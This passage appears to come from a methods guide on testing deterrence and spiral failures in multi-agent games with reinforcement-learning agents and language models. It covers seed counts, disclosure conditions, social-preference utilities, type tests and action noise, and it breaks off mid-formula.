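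With only 22 runs per cell, the method of calculating the interval also matters. Rutterford and colleagues consider the ordinary t-test fairly robust when there are few clusters. Machine learning researchers often use the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the results. But *Position* (2024), a paper on benchmarking in reinforcement learning, found that bootstrap intervals became trustworthy only with at least 100 seeds for each algorithm and task.

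Using the same seeds in all four cells may reduce the number of runs needed. If some seeds make every pair more warlike, comparing cells within each seed removes that variation. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, used 22 shared seeds to compare learned government policies with and without a universal basic income in a simulated economy. For the effect on wealth inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, pairing gave an interval from −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unpaired gave −0.097 to 0.018, which leaves the direction of the effect in doubt. If outcomes in the four cells had equal variances and a correlation of 0.5 across seeds, pairing would halve the runs needed. But if seeds that produced more conflict in one cell tended to produce less in another, pairing could make the estimate less precise.

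### Justified fear and disclosure

Even if firmness provokes the security-seeking Ben, he may not have misread anything. Perhaps Ana's weapons made an attack attractive to her, so he was right to be afraid. Or perhaps training had taught him to attack anyone with a valve, whatever he thought they would do with it. The conflict rate would be 50% in each case.

To find out, the experimenter can add *disclosure conditions*, in which Ben truthfully learns a fact that is normally hidden. In one, he learns Ana's type, that she prefers peace to attacking him. In another, he learns her resolve, that she will fight back. If conflict came from a mistake about one of these facts, revealing it should reduce conflict. Continuing the invented example:

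| Cell | Nothing disclosed | Ana's type disclosed | Ana's resolve disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security-seeking Ben, firm Ana | 50% | 15% | 48% |
| Greedy Ben, conciliatory Ana | 65% | 68% | 26% |

Disclosing Ana's type removes 35 of the 50 points of conflict in the top row, so an estimated 70% of that conflict came from misreading her aims. Disclosing her resolve removes 39 of the 65 points in the bottom row, or 60%. The remaining conflict has some other cause. These percentages are less precise than the point reductions. With 100 independent runs in each condition, the 95% interval for the 70% estimate would be about 50% to 82%.

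Experimenters have to disclose the facts separately because revealing one can correct one belief while changing another. A greedy Ben who learns that Ana is peaceful may decide that she is also soft, and attack more readily. Glaser points out that the deterrence model already assumes that the aggressor knows the defender is not greedy. If that is right, revealing Ana's type should make little difference to Ben, as in the table.

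Telling only Ben that Ana prefers peace may not end the fighting, because if she is free to strike first, he may still worry that she will attack out of fear of him. The experimenter then needs a further condition in which both farmers learn each other's type and know that the other has learned theirs. If the fighting ends only under this public disclosure, the mistake was about what the other side believed, and Ben had not necessarily misread the valve.

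The calculation also assumes that Ben understands and believes the disclosed fact. A reinforcement-learning agent has to learn what the information means. The experimenter can give it an input that shows Ana's type in some training episodes and stays blank in others, then test the same trained network both ways. This avoids a new set of training runs for every condition, though it is worth training a few agents without the extra input to check that they behave similarly when nothing is disclosed. Adding a sentence to a language model's prompt might change the model's behaviour merely by drawing attention to Ana. A control prompt can instead add a true but irrelevant sentence of the same length, for example that her valve is made of brass.

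Yoder and Haynes tried to separate justified fear from excessive fear. Their experiment randomly assigned people benign or hostile payoffs, and players knew only the probability that their partner was benign. Yoder and Haynes used the actual rates of cooperation to calculate when a benign player should have been willing to cooperate in the opening round. In those cases, benign players still defected 43.4% of the time. The defectors later guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated, so their pessimism seems to have been partly a mistake. But Yoder and Haynes acknowledge that dislike of risk may also have contributed. A disclosure condition would help separate the motives for defecting, because someone who disliked the risk of meeting a hostile partner should cooperate once that risk was gone, while someone who wanted to beat the other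 player might not.

### Wrong beliefs about the population

Disclosure shows that Ben was wrong about this Ana, but not whether his suspicion was reasonable. In the earlier illustration, 40 of 100 possible Anas fitted valves and 16 of those 40 intended to attack. A Ben who had learned from that population would attack all 40 and be wrong about 24 of them, but attacking was the better bet given what he knew. If he goes on attacking in a population where only 4 of the 40 valve owners intend to attack, his starting probabilities, or *priors*, are wrong. Better information about individual Anas would help in both populations, but in the second, telling him the correct proportion would be enough to stop him attacking.

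Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that their model works the same way whether the initial probability of a bad opponent is accurate or only the other player's belief. An experimenter can therefore create excessive mistrust by training the opponent in one population and testing it in another. The experimenter should then report results against the mix of types in both populations. Otherwise, readers cannot tell an agent that reasons badly from one with unusual experience. Yoder and Haynes avoided this problem by telling their players the true probability, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

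### Scripted and learned postures

The easiest way to assign a posture is to script it. A firm Ana always fits the valve and a conciliatory Ana never does, and nothing about Ben can influence which script she follows. The conciliatory script must be conciliatory until Ben actually attacks, and then resist. If Ana keeps conceding after Ben has cut her pipe, he was right to think that she would not resist, and there has been no deterrence failure. The firm script must never attack first.

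If Ben trains for long enough against one script, he will also learn that this valve is never used, and the spiral failures will disappear. The experimenter should therefore train him against a mixture of Anas, some dangerous and some weak, so that her posture remains an unreliable guide to her aims and resolve. The four-cell test then uses only the peaceful Ana who fights back.

Letting Ana learn her own posture is more realistic, but it can ruin the comparison. Suppose she becomes good at telling the two types of Ben apart, and is firm with 80% of greedy Bens and 20% of security-seeking ones. With equal numbers of each type and the conflict rates above, conflict would follow 30% of her firm choices and 29% of her conciliatory ones. Posture would seem to make almost no difference because Ana was choosing it well. Sorting the runs by Ben's type would only partly fix this, since Ana might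 also respond to differences among greedy Bens.

In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models chose their own postures, and opponents reportedly escalated because they trusted GPT-5.2 not to respond aggressively. This looks like a deterrence failure, but the experimenters did not assign restraint at random, so its effect can't be separated from the effects of other differences between GPT-5.2 and the other models. Isolating the effect of restraint would require making the same model restrained in some games and firm in others.

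A compromise is to train a pool of firm and conciliatory defenders, stop their learning, and pair them with opponents at random. These defenders behave less mechanically than a script, but their posture still cannot depend on the opponent they face in the test. Before using them, the experimenter should check how often they attack without provocation. If a firm defender has learned to strike first, opponents are right to fear it, so it should be left out of the experiment.

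### Postures in between

Testing two postures is enough to reveal opposite effects but may miss the best policy. Jervis hoped for policies that would combine threats with reassurance, and such a policy might lie between the two postures. In *Response to Partial Tit-for-Tat Strategies in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Pool and Grofman had 41 West German adolescents play 100-round games against a computer that copied their last move with a set probability. The study used two different probabilities. An experimenter could similarly vary Ana's firmness by changing how often she punishes Ben for drawing more than his share.

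Ben has to experience the variation within a game. If Ana tossed a coin at the start and was then wholly firm or wholly conciliatory, the conflict rate would only be an average of the original cells, 35% for the security-seeking Ben and 45% for the greedy one. She might do better by punishing half of his excesses. If that reduced conflict to 25% with the security-seeking Ben and 30% with the greedy one, it would be a good choice whenever she thought the two types equally likely. Glaser similarly notes that opponents' greed and insecurity are matters of degree, and that an adversary's position on each scale can affect which policy is best. But each extra level adds cells, so it makes sense to establish the opposite effects at the extremes first.

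### What to fix in advance

There are many ways to analyse an experiment like this, and some will produce a striking contrast by chance. The experimenter can guard against this by writing down the main choices before seeing any results (*pre-registration*). For a crossed design, the plan should define what counts as an attack, give the predicted sign of both posture effects, and name the interaction contrast as the main result. It should also specify the mix of types in training and in the test, and which disclosure is expected to reduce conflict in which cell. Kahan and colleagues ask trial designers to say whether they expect an interaction and whether they allowed for one when choosing the sample size.

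The plan should include the smallest effect that would count as support. Reveron-Fonseca predicted that an agent with memory would beat, by at least 15 points, a memory-free agent of the same size that could see a clock. The difference was statistically significant but only 3.3 points, so he reported the prediction as unsupported. He also kept back a set of new maps for the final test and did not open it until he had settled the analysis. In the well game, the equivalent would be a set of unseen layouts or, for language models, unseen descriptions of the dispute.

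The plan should also state the number of training runs and a rule for adding more. Without such a rule, someone could keep adding runs until the contrast became significant and then stop. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains how to choose the number from the error rates the experimenter is willing to accept. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of memory in software agents, used a pre-registered schedule that allowed one comparison to grow from eight seeds to eleven. Its models ran on servers whose output varied even with a fixed seed, so runs were not exactly reproducible, and the study based every claim on contrasts across seeds.

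## Building greedy and security-seeking opponents

The crossed design needs one Ben who is greedy and another who is security-seeking. An experimenter can give them different payoffs, add a social preference to their rewards or script their moves. If Ben is a language model, the experimenter can also prompt or fine-tune him. Any of these methods can produce an agent whose motives do not match its label. For example, if a supposedly security-seeking Ben attacks Ana because he resents her being richer, the experimenter will count a spiral failure where there was none.

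### Writing each type's payoffs

The most direct method is to write a separate payoff table for each type, as laboratory experiments do when they assign types to people. Take a prisoner's dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, which has a greed of 2 and a fear of 1. In a single round, nothing can deter a selfish agent with these payoffs. If the experimenter lowers P to −1, so that a fight hurts both sides, fear falls to −1 and the game becomes Chicken. If the counterpart defects with probability p, the agent's expected gain from defecting is 2(1 − p) − p, or 2 − 3p. The agent attacks only if it estimates that resistance is less than two-thirds likely, so firmness can deter it.

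To get a security-seeking agent, the experimenter can instead raise R to 6 in the original table. Greed is then −1 and fear is still 1, as in the earlier stag hunt.

This is harder in a grid world, where payoffs build up from many small events such as eating an apple. Changing what an apple is worth to one type may also change how long that type will fight over a patch of them. Many researchers therefore keep the game's rewards and add a term for the agent's preferences about other agents' rewards. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) takes this approach from interdependence theory in social psychology, in which the rules of a game supply a *given matrix* of payoffs, and each player transforms it according to their own preferences and acts on the resulting *effective matrix*. The experimenter has to calculate greed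 and fear from the effective matrix to find out which type a social preference creates.

### Aversion to inequality

In 1999 the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a utility function for people who dislike unequal outcomes. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted it for learning agents. If player i receives r_i in a game with N players, its utility is

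U_i = r_i − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(r_i − r_j, 0),

where the sums cover all the other players j. The weight α sets how much the agent suffers from having less than others, and β how much it suffers from having more. Hughes and colleagues compare the two to envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players get equal payoffs when they make the same choice, so R and P do not change. When one exploits the other, their payoffs differ by 5, so the exploiter's payoff becomes 5 − 5β and the victim's becomes −5α.

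| | Given matrix | Effective matrix | With α = 1, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 5 | 5 − 5β | 2.5 |
| R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S | 0 | −5α | −5 |
| Greed (T − R) | 2 | 2 − 5β | −0.5 |
| Fear (P − S) | 1 | 1 + 5α | 6 |

A β above 0.4 removes the greed, while any positive α increases the fear. The agent in the last column is security-seeking but extremely nervous. Its expected gain from defecting is −0.5(1 − p) + 6p, so it cooperates only if p is at most 1/13. In other words, it must think cooperation at least 92% likely. If its suspicion started at 0.2, as Ben's did in the well game, it would attack whether or not Ana fitted a valve, and the experiment would show no effect of posture.

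Setting α to zero gives a steadier agent. With β still at 0.5, greed is −0.5 and fear is 1, so the agent cooperates if it thinks the other player is at least 67% likely to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is larger than β in most people, so this agent would be unusual, but for this experiment knowing its motive matters more than making it typical.

### Weighting the other player's payoff

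*Social value orientation* describes how much someone weighs another's payoff against their own. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) lists several orientations besides plain selfishness. A prosocial person maximises everyone's total, an altruist maximises what others get, and a competitive person maximises the difference between their own payoff and other people's. The usual formula expresses the orientation as an angle φ:

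U = cos φ × own payoff + sin φ × other's payoff.

At 0° the agent cares only about itself, at 45° it weighs both payoffs equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other. In the same prisoner's dilemma, this gives

greed = 2 cos φ − 3 sin φ and fear = cos φ − 4 sin φ.

As the angle increases, fear disappears at 14° and greed at 34°. Between these angles, the agent defects if it expects its partner to cooperate and cooperates if it expects its partner to defect. Above 34° it cooperates whatever it expects, so in this game it is an altruist. No angle produces a security-seeking agent, because fear always disappears before greed. An exploited agent gets nothing while its partner gets 5, which makes exploitation less bad for an agent that cares about its partner and worse for an envious one. A competitive agent, at −45°, has more greed and fear than a selfish one, so it always defects and cannot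 serve as the greedy type either.

The order can be different in other games. In general, greed disappears when tan φ = (T − R)/(R − S), and fear when tan φ = (P − S)/(T − P). If a symmetric game begins with both motives, greed disappears first exactly when

T − R < P − S.

To see why, let g be greed, f be fear and d be R − P, which is positive. Greed disappears before fear if g/(d + f) < f/(g + d). This is equivalent to g(g + d) < f(f + d), which holds whenever g is smaller than f. The condition fails in the worked game because greed is 2 and fear is 1. If S were −3, fear would be 4, greed would disappear at 18° and fear at 45°, and any angle between the two would make the agent security-seeking.

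McKee and colleagues used a different formula. They calculated a *reward angle* θ, the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own, and penalised the agent for missing a target angle:

U = r − w |θ_target − θ|,

where w sets the size of the penalty. With a target of 45°, equal outcomes carry no penalty, and both exploiting and being exploited miss the target by 45°, or π/4 radians. In the worked game, greed is therefore 2 − wπ/4 and fear is 1 + wπ/4. A w above about 2.55 makes the agent security-seeking, much as inequity aversion does. A target of 90° with the same w makes it an altruist.

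There is also a third version. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, added the linear formula to the agent's ordinary reward, so that the agent counts its own payoff twice. If the social term has a weight of 1, an agent labelled 45° acts like one at 22.5° in the linear formula. Two papers can therefore report "agents with an orientation of 45°" and mean opposite types:

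| Formula, set to 45° | Greed | Fear | Behaviour in the worked game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear weighting | −0.71 | −2.12 | Always cooperates |
| Own reward plus linear weighting | 1.29 | −1.12 | Exploits cooperators, gives way to defectors |
| Target angle, w = 4 | −1.14 | 4.14 | Cooperates unless afraid |

Another option is to combine concern for the other player with a dislike of inequality. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, used the utility

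U = (a × own^ρ + (1 − a) × other^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where a is the agent's selfishness and a lower ρ means a stronger preference for equality. If ρ is negative, an outcome in which either player gets nothing is worth nothing to the agent. In the worked game T and S both become 0, so greed is −3 and fear stays at 1. This security-seeking agent is far calmer than the inequity-averse one with α = 1, because it cooperates if it thinks cooperation at least 25% likely.

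### What learning agents did with these preferences

In a grid world, players receive their rewards at different moments, so an agent that has just eaten an apple would seem to be ahead for only one step. Hughes and colleagues solved this by comparing running totals that fade with time:

e_j(t) = γλ e_j(t − 1) + r_j(t),

where γ is the discount factor and λ sets how quickly old rewards fade. This also makes the weights harder to interpret, because the agent feels each apple's effect on the gap for many steps. If γλ were 0.95, one apple would add 20 to the gap in total, summed over all later steps. A β of 0.05, which gave Hughes and colleagues their strongest results, could then cancel the apple's entire reward while the agent stayed ahead of everyone else. The same β would reduce greed in the one-shot game only from 2 to 1.75.

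Hughes and colleagues trained groups of five agents in two games. In *Cleanup*, apples stop growing unless an agent leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. When all five agents had guilt, two of them regularly cleaned and the group earned much more than selfish agents did, while envy did not help. In *Harvest*, apples grow back only near other apples. One envious agent among five was enough to preserve the apples, because it punished agents that took too many. Each use of its punishment beam deducted 1 point from the envious agent and 50 from the target, and these penalties wasted a lot of reward.

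That result was encouraging for research on cooperation, but it is a warning for anyone building a security-seeking Ben. The envious agents attacked because they had less than others, without being threatened first. Hughes and colleagues showed this more directly in a game called *Take apples*, where two players are in separate rooms and one starts with twice as many apples. The poorer player can press a button that removes the richer player's uncollected apples, but gains nothing by doing so. Envious agents pressed the button and selfish agents did not.

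Unequal payoffs can have the same effect on agents with a target angle. In a version of Harvest from *Fairness over Equality*, five agents earned 0.5 for each apple and five earned 1.5. The poorer agents appeared to single out the richer ones for attack, since temporarily removing them from the game narrowed the gap. Rescaling each agent's running total by the range of values it had reached so far eliminated this pattern. The risk is greater in a crossed design, because the experimenter may deliberately give Ana and Ben different payoffs.

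McKee and colleagues mainly studied variety within populations. They trained populations of 30 agents and sampled five for each game. Populations with mixed orientations had higher median returns than uniform ones (27.8 against 15.8 in a version of Harvest, and 14.4 against 4.2 in Cleanup). Agents with higher target angles did more cleaning and spared more of the last apples in a patch, but they behaved somewhat more selfishly than their targets implied. In Cleanup, uniform populations with a target of 45° had an average collective return of 1.1, compared with −9.9 for selfish populations and 564 for altruistic ones. An experimenter could hardly have told the 45° agents from the selfish ones by these returns alone.

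A preference that works in one setting can also fail in another. Mohamed and colleagues gave seven agents the inequity aversion used by Hughes and colleagues, but with a different learning algorithm and their own version of Harvest. The agents nearly stopped harvesting or shot at one another, and their average collective return was −1,935.

These preferences usually require each agent to see the others' rewards. That is a problem in an experiment about hidden motives, because Ben may be able to work out Ana's type from her reward. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by training each agent to predict its own reward and then apply that prediction to what it sees the others do. But the agent then judges the others by its own values, so a greedy Ben would assess Ana's position as if she were greedy too. When inequity-averse agents trained this way had a limited view of the map, they stopped cooperating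 because they reacted to reward gaps that did not exist.

Researchers usually choose the strength of a social preference by trial and error. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to estimate it from data on 40 people who made gambles that affected a partner. They got a guilt weight of 1.118 with a standard error of 7.39, so the data were compatible with almost any weight, including zero. Agents trained with the estimated weight chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the human 48.4%, but they trained each version of the agents with only one seed, so the close match may be luck.

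Mehta and Shah also mention *potential-based* reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policies are best. It gives the agent a bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for moving from situation s to s′, where Φ is a score the designer assigns to each situation. Over a whole episode, these bonuses cancel except for a term the agent cannot influence. The method can therefore help either Ben learn faster, but it cannot turn one type into the other.

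### Scripted opponents

Scripting Ben makes his behaviour certain, but it can also fix the result in advance. If his rule is "attack anyone with a valve", Ana's firmness will provoke him every time, and the experimenter will learn nothing about how learning agents respond to firmness. A better script tracks how hostile and how resolute Ben believes Ana to be, and compares both estimates with thresholds derived from his payoffs.

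Even then, a scripted Ben is mainly useful for testing the experiment. Before spending money on training, the experimenter can run both scripted types through the four cells and check that the game and the analysis give the expected pattern. Learning agents can also train with scripted partners, or with ready-made opponents such as the aggressive background agents in Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games.

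### Prompting and fine-tuning language models

The easiest way to give a language model a type is to describe a personality in its prompt. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When artificial minds negotiate*, using 17 open-source models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. The models played the *ultimatum game*, where a proposer divides a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the division. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. Proposers chose between splitting €40 equally and keeping €32. Responders were always offered €8. The prompts described five levels of selfishness, from putting fairness before personal gain to ruthlessly pursuing one's own interests.

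The prompts had a large effect on proposers, who made the fair offer 91% of the time at the least selfish level and 17% at the most selfish. Responders' choices changed much less and in no consistent direction. They accepted 69% of offers at the least selfish level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the most selfish. Yet the reasons the models gave shifted steadily in both roles. The word "fairness" appeared in 89% of explanations at the least selfish level and in 9% at the most selfish. An experimenter who read only the responders' explanations would have concluded that the prompts changed responders' motives far more than their choices suggest.

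Ferraz and colleagues think that personality matters less when the payoffs leave little room for interpretation, as in a choice between €8 and nothing. The responder's choice is also a poor test of type, because selfish and forgiving responders should both accept. Even so, models at the most selfish level refused the €8 a quarter of the time, which a responder that cared only about money would never do. The prompt apparently made them talk like selfish people without making them maximise their payoffs.

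In a follow-up with five of the models, Ferraz and colleagues spelled out what each level of selfishness implied for the payoffs in each role. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance then rose from −0.29 to 0.46. Stating what a type wants from the game therefore seems more effective than describing its character, but a prompt that recommends a choice is close to a script.

Personality prompts can change behaviour in other settings. In *Investigating and Extending Homans' Social Exchange Theory* (2025), language-model agents traded resources, and those set to be "proself" delivered less than they had promised more often than "prosocial" ones. But a greedy Ben must also hold back when he expects resistance, and a model told to be ruthless may attack anyway. For the well game, it would be safer to tell the model that an unopposed attack gains it 4 points, that a resisted one loses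 it 6, and that it should maximise its points. The security-seeking prompt should differ only in the payoffs.

Fine-tuning trains the model further, either on examples of good play by the desired type or by letting it play and rewarding it with that type's payoffs. Examples are simpler, but a model may copy the attacks in them without learning when to attack. Training on payoffs is closer to ordinary reinforcement learning, though the model keeps what it already learned from text. Fine-tuning might also change how the model interprets threats, so that the two types would differ in their beliefs as well as their motives. The experimenter can reduce this risk by starting both types from the same model and varying only the payoffs in training. Fine-tuning takes more compute than prompting and needs repeating with several seeds, so it makes sense to try payoff prompts first and fine-tune only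 if the model's choices fail the tests below.

### Testing a type before using it

Three test partners are enough to distinguish the two types. A *harmless* partner never attacks, but resists if Ben attacks it. A *defenceless* partner neither attacks nor resists. An *armed* partner resists, and also attacks half the time if Ben leaves it alone. Ben must know these facts, either from a truthful disclosure or from experience with that partner, because the aim is to test his motives separately from his beliefs. With the payoffs from the well game, the correct choices are:

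| Test partner | Security-seeking Ben | Greedy Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Waits (0 against −3) | Waits (0 against −6) |
| Defenceless | Waits (0 against −3) | Attacks (4 against 0) |
| Armed | Attacks (−3 against −5) | Waits (0 against −6) |

The first number in each bracket is the payoff from the correct choice, and the second is the payoff from the alternative. An agent that leaves all three partners alone may be an altruist, or may not have learned how to attack. One that attacks both the defenceless partner and the armed one probably has both motives, like the greedy but insecure states that Glaser described. An attack on the harmless partner suggests envy, competitiveness or habit. To detect envy, the experimenter should repeat this test with a harmless partner visibly richer than Ben, as in Take apples.

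The experimenter next finds the belief at which each agent switches actions. For the security-seeking Ben, the experimenter varies how often the armed partner attacks, and Ben should switch from waiting to attacking when that rate reaches about 30%. For the greedy Ben, the experimenter varies how often a partner that never attacks resists, and Ben should stop attacking when that rate reaches about 40%. The measured switching points need not match these values exactly, but like the calculated thresholds, they have to lie within the range over which the valve changes Ben's beliefs. An agent whose switching point falls outside that range is unsuitable for the experiment, even if it is of the right type.

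A language model also needs checks on wording. Its choices should stay the same when the experimenter renames the actions, lists them in a different order or replaces the well with a disputed border. They should reverse when the experimenter swaps the two types' payoffs without changing the rest of the prompt. If either check fails, the model is probably responding more to the story than to the payoffs.

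The experimenter should test every trained agent individually before assigning Ana's posture, using a pass mark set in advance (for example, the correct choice in 80% of games with each partner). Rejecting an agent then cannot favour the firm cells over the conciliatory ones. The number of rejections is worth publishing too. If only three in ten runs produce a security-seeking agent, the agents that pass may be unusual in other ways, and changing the payoffs would be better than training until enough agents pass.

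## Controlling action noise and the visibility of intentions

An opponent that has passed these tests has a known motive, but it may still start a fight over something Ana didn't mean to do. Suppose Ben finds water spraying from his pipe. Ana may have cut it on purpose, or her spade may have slipped while she was digging. In the earlier case of the misheard repairs, his pipe was not damaged at all. An experimenter who wants to measure misreading has to control these possibilities separately.

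### Slips, false alarms and hidden intentions

An *execution error* changes what an agent does. For example, Ana intends to leave Ben's pipe alone but damages it, and Ben loses water whatever he believes about the cause. An *observation error* changes only what an agent sees or hears. If Ben mistakenly hears that Ana damaged his pipe, the pipe is still intact and he has lost nothing. Ana will normally notice her own slip, but not Ben's mishearing. *Action noise* means errors of either kind that the experimenter imposes. It does not include the random actions that a learning algorithm takes during training.

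Experimenters can control the visibility of intentions separately from the error rate. After an execution error, they can show Ben only the damaged pipe, or also show him what Ana intended. After an observation error, they can show him what she really did. Without errors, an agent's action already reveals its intended action. An experiment that compares a noisy game with an error-free one therefore combines two effects of noise: accidental harm and the victim's uncertainty about whether the harm was deliberate.

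Ben can know that Ana meant to fit her valve without knowing why, so making her intentions visible cannot replace disclosing her type. An accident leads to a spiral failure if Ben takes it for an attack and retaliates to protect himself, and Ana then takes his retaliation for aggression. Ben's misreading of the accident is not enough, because a slip is not a defensive move.

### One slip, move by move

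*Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies its counterpart's last move. *Tit-for-two-tats* defects only after its counterpart has defected twice in a row. In the table, C stands for cooperating and D for defecting. The only error is Ana's slip in round 2.

| Round | Ana, tit-for-tat | Ben, tit-for-tat | Ana, tit-for-two-tats | Ben, tit-for-two-tats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
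| 2 | D (slip) | C | D (slip) | C |
| 3 | C | D | C | C |
| 4 | D | C | C | C |
| 5 | C | D | C | C |

The tit-for-tat players take turns punishing each other for the last punishment. Suppose a player who cooperates loses 2 points and gives the other player 8. Under mutual cooperation, each player earns 6 points a round. In the alternating pattern, each earns 8 and −2 in turn, an average of 3. One slip has halved their average payoff, and only another slip can break the pattern. Both return to cooperating if the player who was about to defect cooperates by accident, but both go on defecting if the player who was about to cooperate defects by accident.

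The lenient players recover at once, but a greedy agent can exploit them. An agent that alternates between defecting and cooperating never provokes tit-for-two-tats, so it averages 7 points a round while its victim averages 2. Visible intentions would remove this trade-off. A version of tit-for-tat that copies the counterpart's last *intended* move ignores Ana's slip but responds immediately to a deliberate defection.

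### What people do when moves can go wrong

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber, 2012), 384 people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with execution errors. The game continued after each round with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. Players then got new partners. In the main treatments, a computer reversed each intended move with probability 1/8. Players learned when the computer had changed their own move, but they saw only their partner's actual move, not the intended one.

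Cooperating always cost 2 points, and the benefit to the partner was 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the treatment. With the smallest benefit, always defecting is the only equilibrium, and players cooperated 32% of the time. With the larger benefits they cooperated between 49% and 61% of the time. For the largest benefit, Fudenberg and colleagues also varied the error rate:

| Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
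|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

Leniency here is how often a cooperating player kept cooperating after the partner's first defection. Forgiveness is how often a player who had stopped cooperating after a partner's defection started cooperating again. Many players said afterwards that they had kept cooperating after a first defection because they assumed it was an error. At the higher error rate, Fudenberg and colleagues estimated that 63% of players used a lenient strategy and only 7% tit-for-tat.

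The lower error rate did not measurably harm cooperation, so an experimenter who wants enough conflicts to study may need a rate closer to 1/8. But at that rate, two players who each move eight times make an average of two errors per game, so the consequences of any single error are harder to trace.

Lenient players have to guess what their partner intended. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, removed the guesswork by showing each player the partner's intended move alongside the actual one. They kept the continuation probability of 7/8 and the error rate of 1/8, and compared cooperation with two other conditions:

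| Benefit to partner | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions shown | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 8 points | 59% | 75% | 78% |

Showing players their partner's intended moves brought cooperation back to roughly the level of the error-free games. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players' next move matched the intention 82% of the time. In the low-benefit game, however, an estimated 15% of players used a strategy that counted accidental defections against their partner as well as deliberate ones. Rand and colleagues suggest that these players disliked earning less than their partner, or feared that the partner would expect retaliation and defect first, but they could not separate the two explanations with their data.

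The extra cooperation is an imperfect measure of how often players had misread each other's intentions. Most of the comparison data came from the 2012 experiment, so participants were not randomly assigned to see intentions. Showing intentions also changes the incentives, because it makes cooperation an equilibrium in the low-benefit game and prevents players from passing off a deliberate defection as an accident. Some of the 28-point gain may therefore have come from players who defected less because their partners would know it was deliberate.

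Outside a laboratory, Ana would usually have to announce her intentions herself, and she could lie. In *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good*, Arechar, Dreber and colleagues (2017) tested this with 312 people in Nottingham, using the same continuation probability and error rate. In half of the sessions, players had to send a message saying which move they had chosen, and the partner saw it together with the actual move. When the benefit of cooperating was twice its cost, messages raised intended cooperation from 33% to 44%. When the benefit was only 1.5 times the cost, intended cooperation was 25% without messages and 21% with them, a difference that could easily be chance. In the opening round, the figures were 39% and 28%, which is weak evidence that messages did harm.

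Players told the truth in 78% of messages in the high-benefit game and 68% in the low-benefit one. Nearly all the lies came from players who chose to defect and then claimed to have cooperated. When a defection came with a claim of good intentions, it was a real accident only 24% of the time in the high-benefit game and 8% in the low-benefit game. The claim still carried some information in the high-benefit game, where the reported rates imply that only about 10% of all observed defections were accidents. When message and action conflicted, players' next move matched the message in 34% of cases, compared with 82% for true intentions. Announcements are therefore a poor substitute for showing agents each other's true intentions, because an agent that retaliates anyway may have understood the message but not believed it.

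Cooperation in these games also varies between groups of players. When the benefit of cooperating was twice the cost and players could not send messages, the Nottingham players cooperated in 47% of opening rounds, while players at Harvard had done so in 75%. Arechar and colleagues attribute the gap to the different participants or to how long the games lasted.

### When misperceptions accumulate

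In all three experiments, both players saw every actual move correctly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky analyse misperceived moves in a repeated version of the sequential security dilemma, where the two players take turns moving first. A dovish move again looks hawkish with probability π, but a hawkish move never looks dovish. Types stay fixed, and each player cares only about the current round. Two normal players end up in peace, permanent conflict or recurring conflict, depending on what they know and remember about past signals.

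A numerical example helps here. Take the earlier payoffs (g = 0.5 and l = 1), and suppose that each player starts by giving a 10% probability to the other being bad and that 5% of dovish moves look hawkish. A normal first mover who expects a normal opponent to respond in kind to whatever it sees will be dovish if its probability that the opponent is bad is at most

1 − l/[(1 + l)(1 − π)],

which is about 47%.

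Suppose first that misperceptions are public, so that Ana knows whenever Ben has mistaken her dovish move for a hawkish one. This mistake may turn Ben hawkish, but Ana can predict that even a normal Ben would react this way, so his hawkish moves don't convince her that he is bad. She keeps making dovish moves until he sees one correctly. Because a bad player never makes a dovish move, Ben then knows that she is normal and becomes dovish too. Two normal players therefore eventually reach peace with probability one.

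If only the observer knows what it saw, a false alarm in the first round can cause permanent conflict:

1. Ana moves first and is dovish, but Ben sees a hawkish move. His probability that she is bad rises from 10% to 69%.
2. Ben moves first in round 2. Since 69% is above the cutoff, he is hawkish.
3. Ana doesn't know about the false alarm. Ben may be bad, he may have misread her in round 1, or she may be misreading him now. Her probability that he is bad rises to 53%, so she is hawkish when she moves first in round 3.
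4. Ben expected a hawkish move from either type of Ana by now, so he learns nothing from it and stays hawkish.

Neither player ever makes the dovish move that would correct the other's belief. The spiral failure occurs in the third step, when Ana takes Ben's defensive response as evidence of bad intentions.

Limited memory has a different effect. In the third version of the model, each player remembers only the latest signal, so players in a conflict don't know how it started. A hawkish signal in the first round is strong evidence of a bad opponent. By round n, any one of n false alarms could have started the conflict, and the probability that the opponent is bad is only

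μ/(μ + (1 − μ)[1 − (1 − π)ⁿ]),

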